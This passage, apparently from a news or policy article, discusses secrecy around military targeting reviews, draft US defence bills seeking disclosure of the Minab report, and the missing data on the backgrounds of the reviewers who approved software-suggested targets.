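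Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knows what reviewers overlook can exploit it. That reason is weaker for totals from a campaign's first day once months have passed. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress contain provisions meant to compel disclosure of the Minab report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the House Armed Services Committee, which might not make it public.

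The backgrounds of the people who approved the targets are also missing. Even with complete logs from Gaza or Iran, researchers could not tell whether former pilots judge software better than other reviewers unless the logs also recorded which reviewers had learned to fly.
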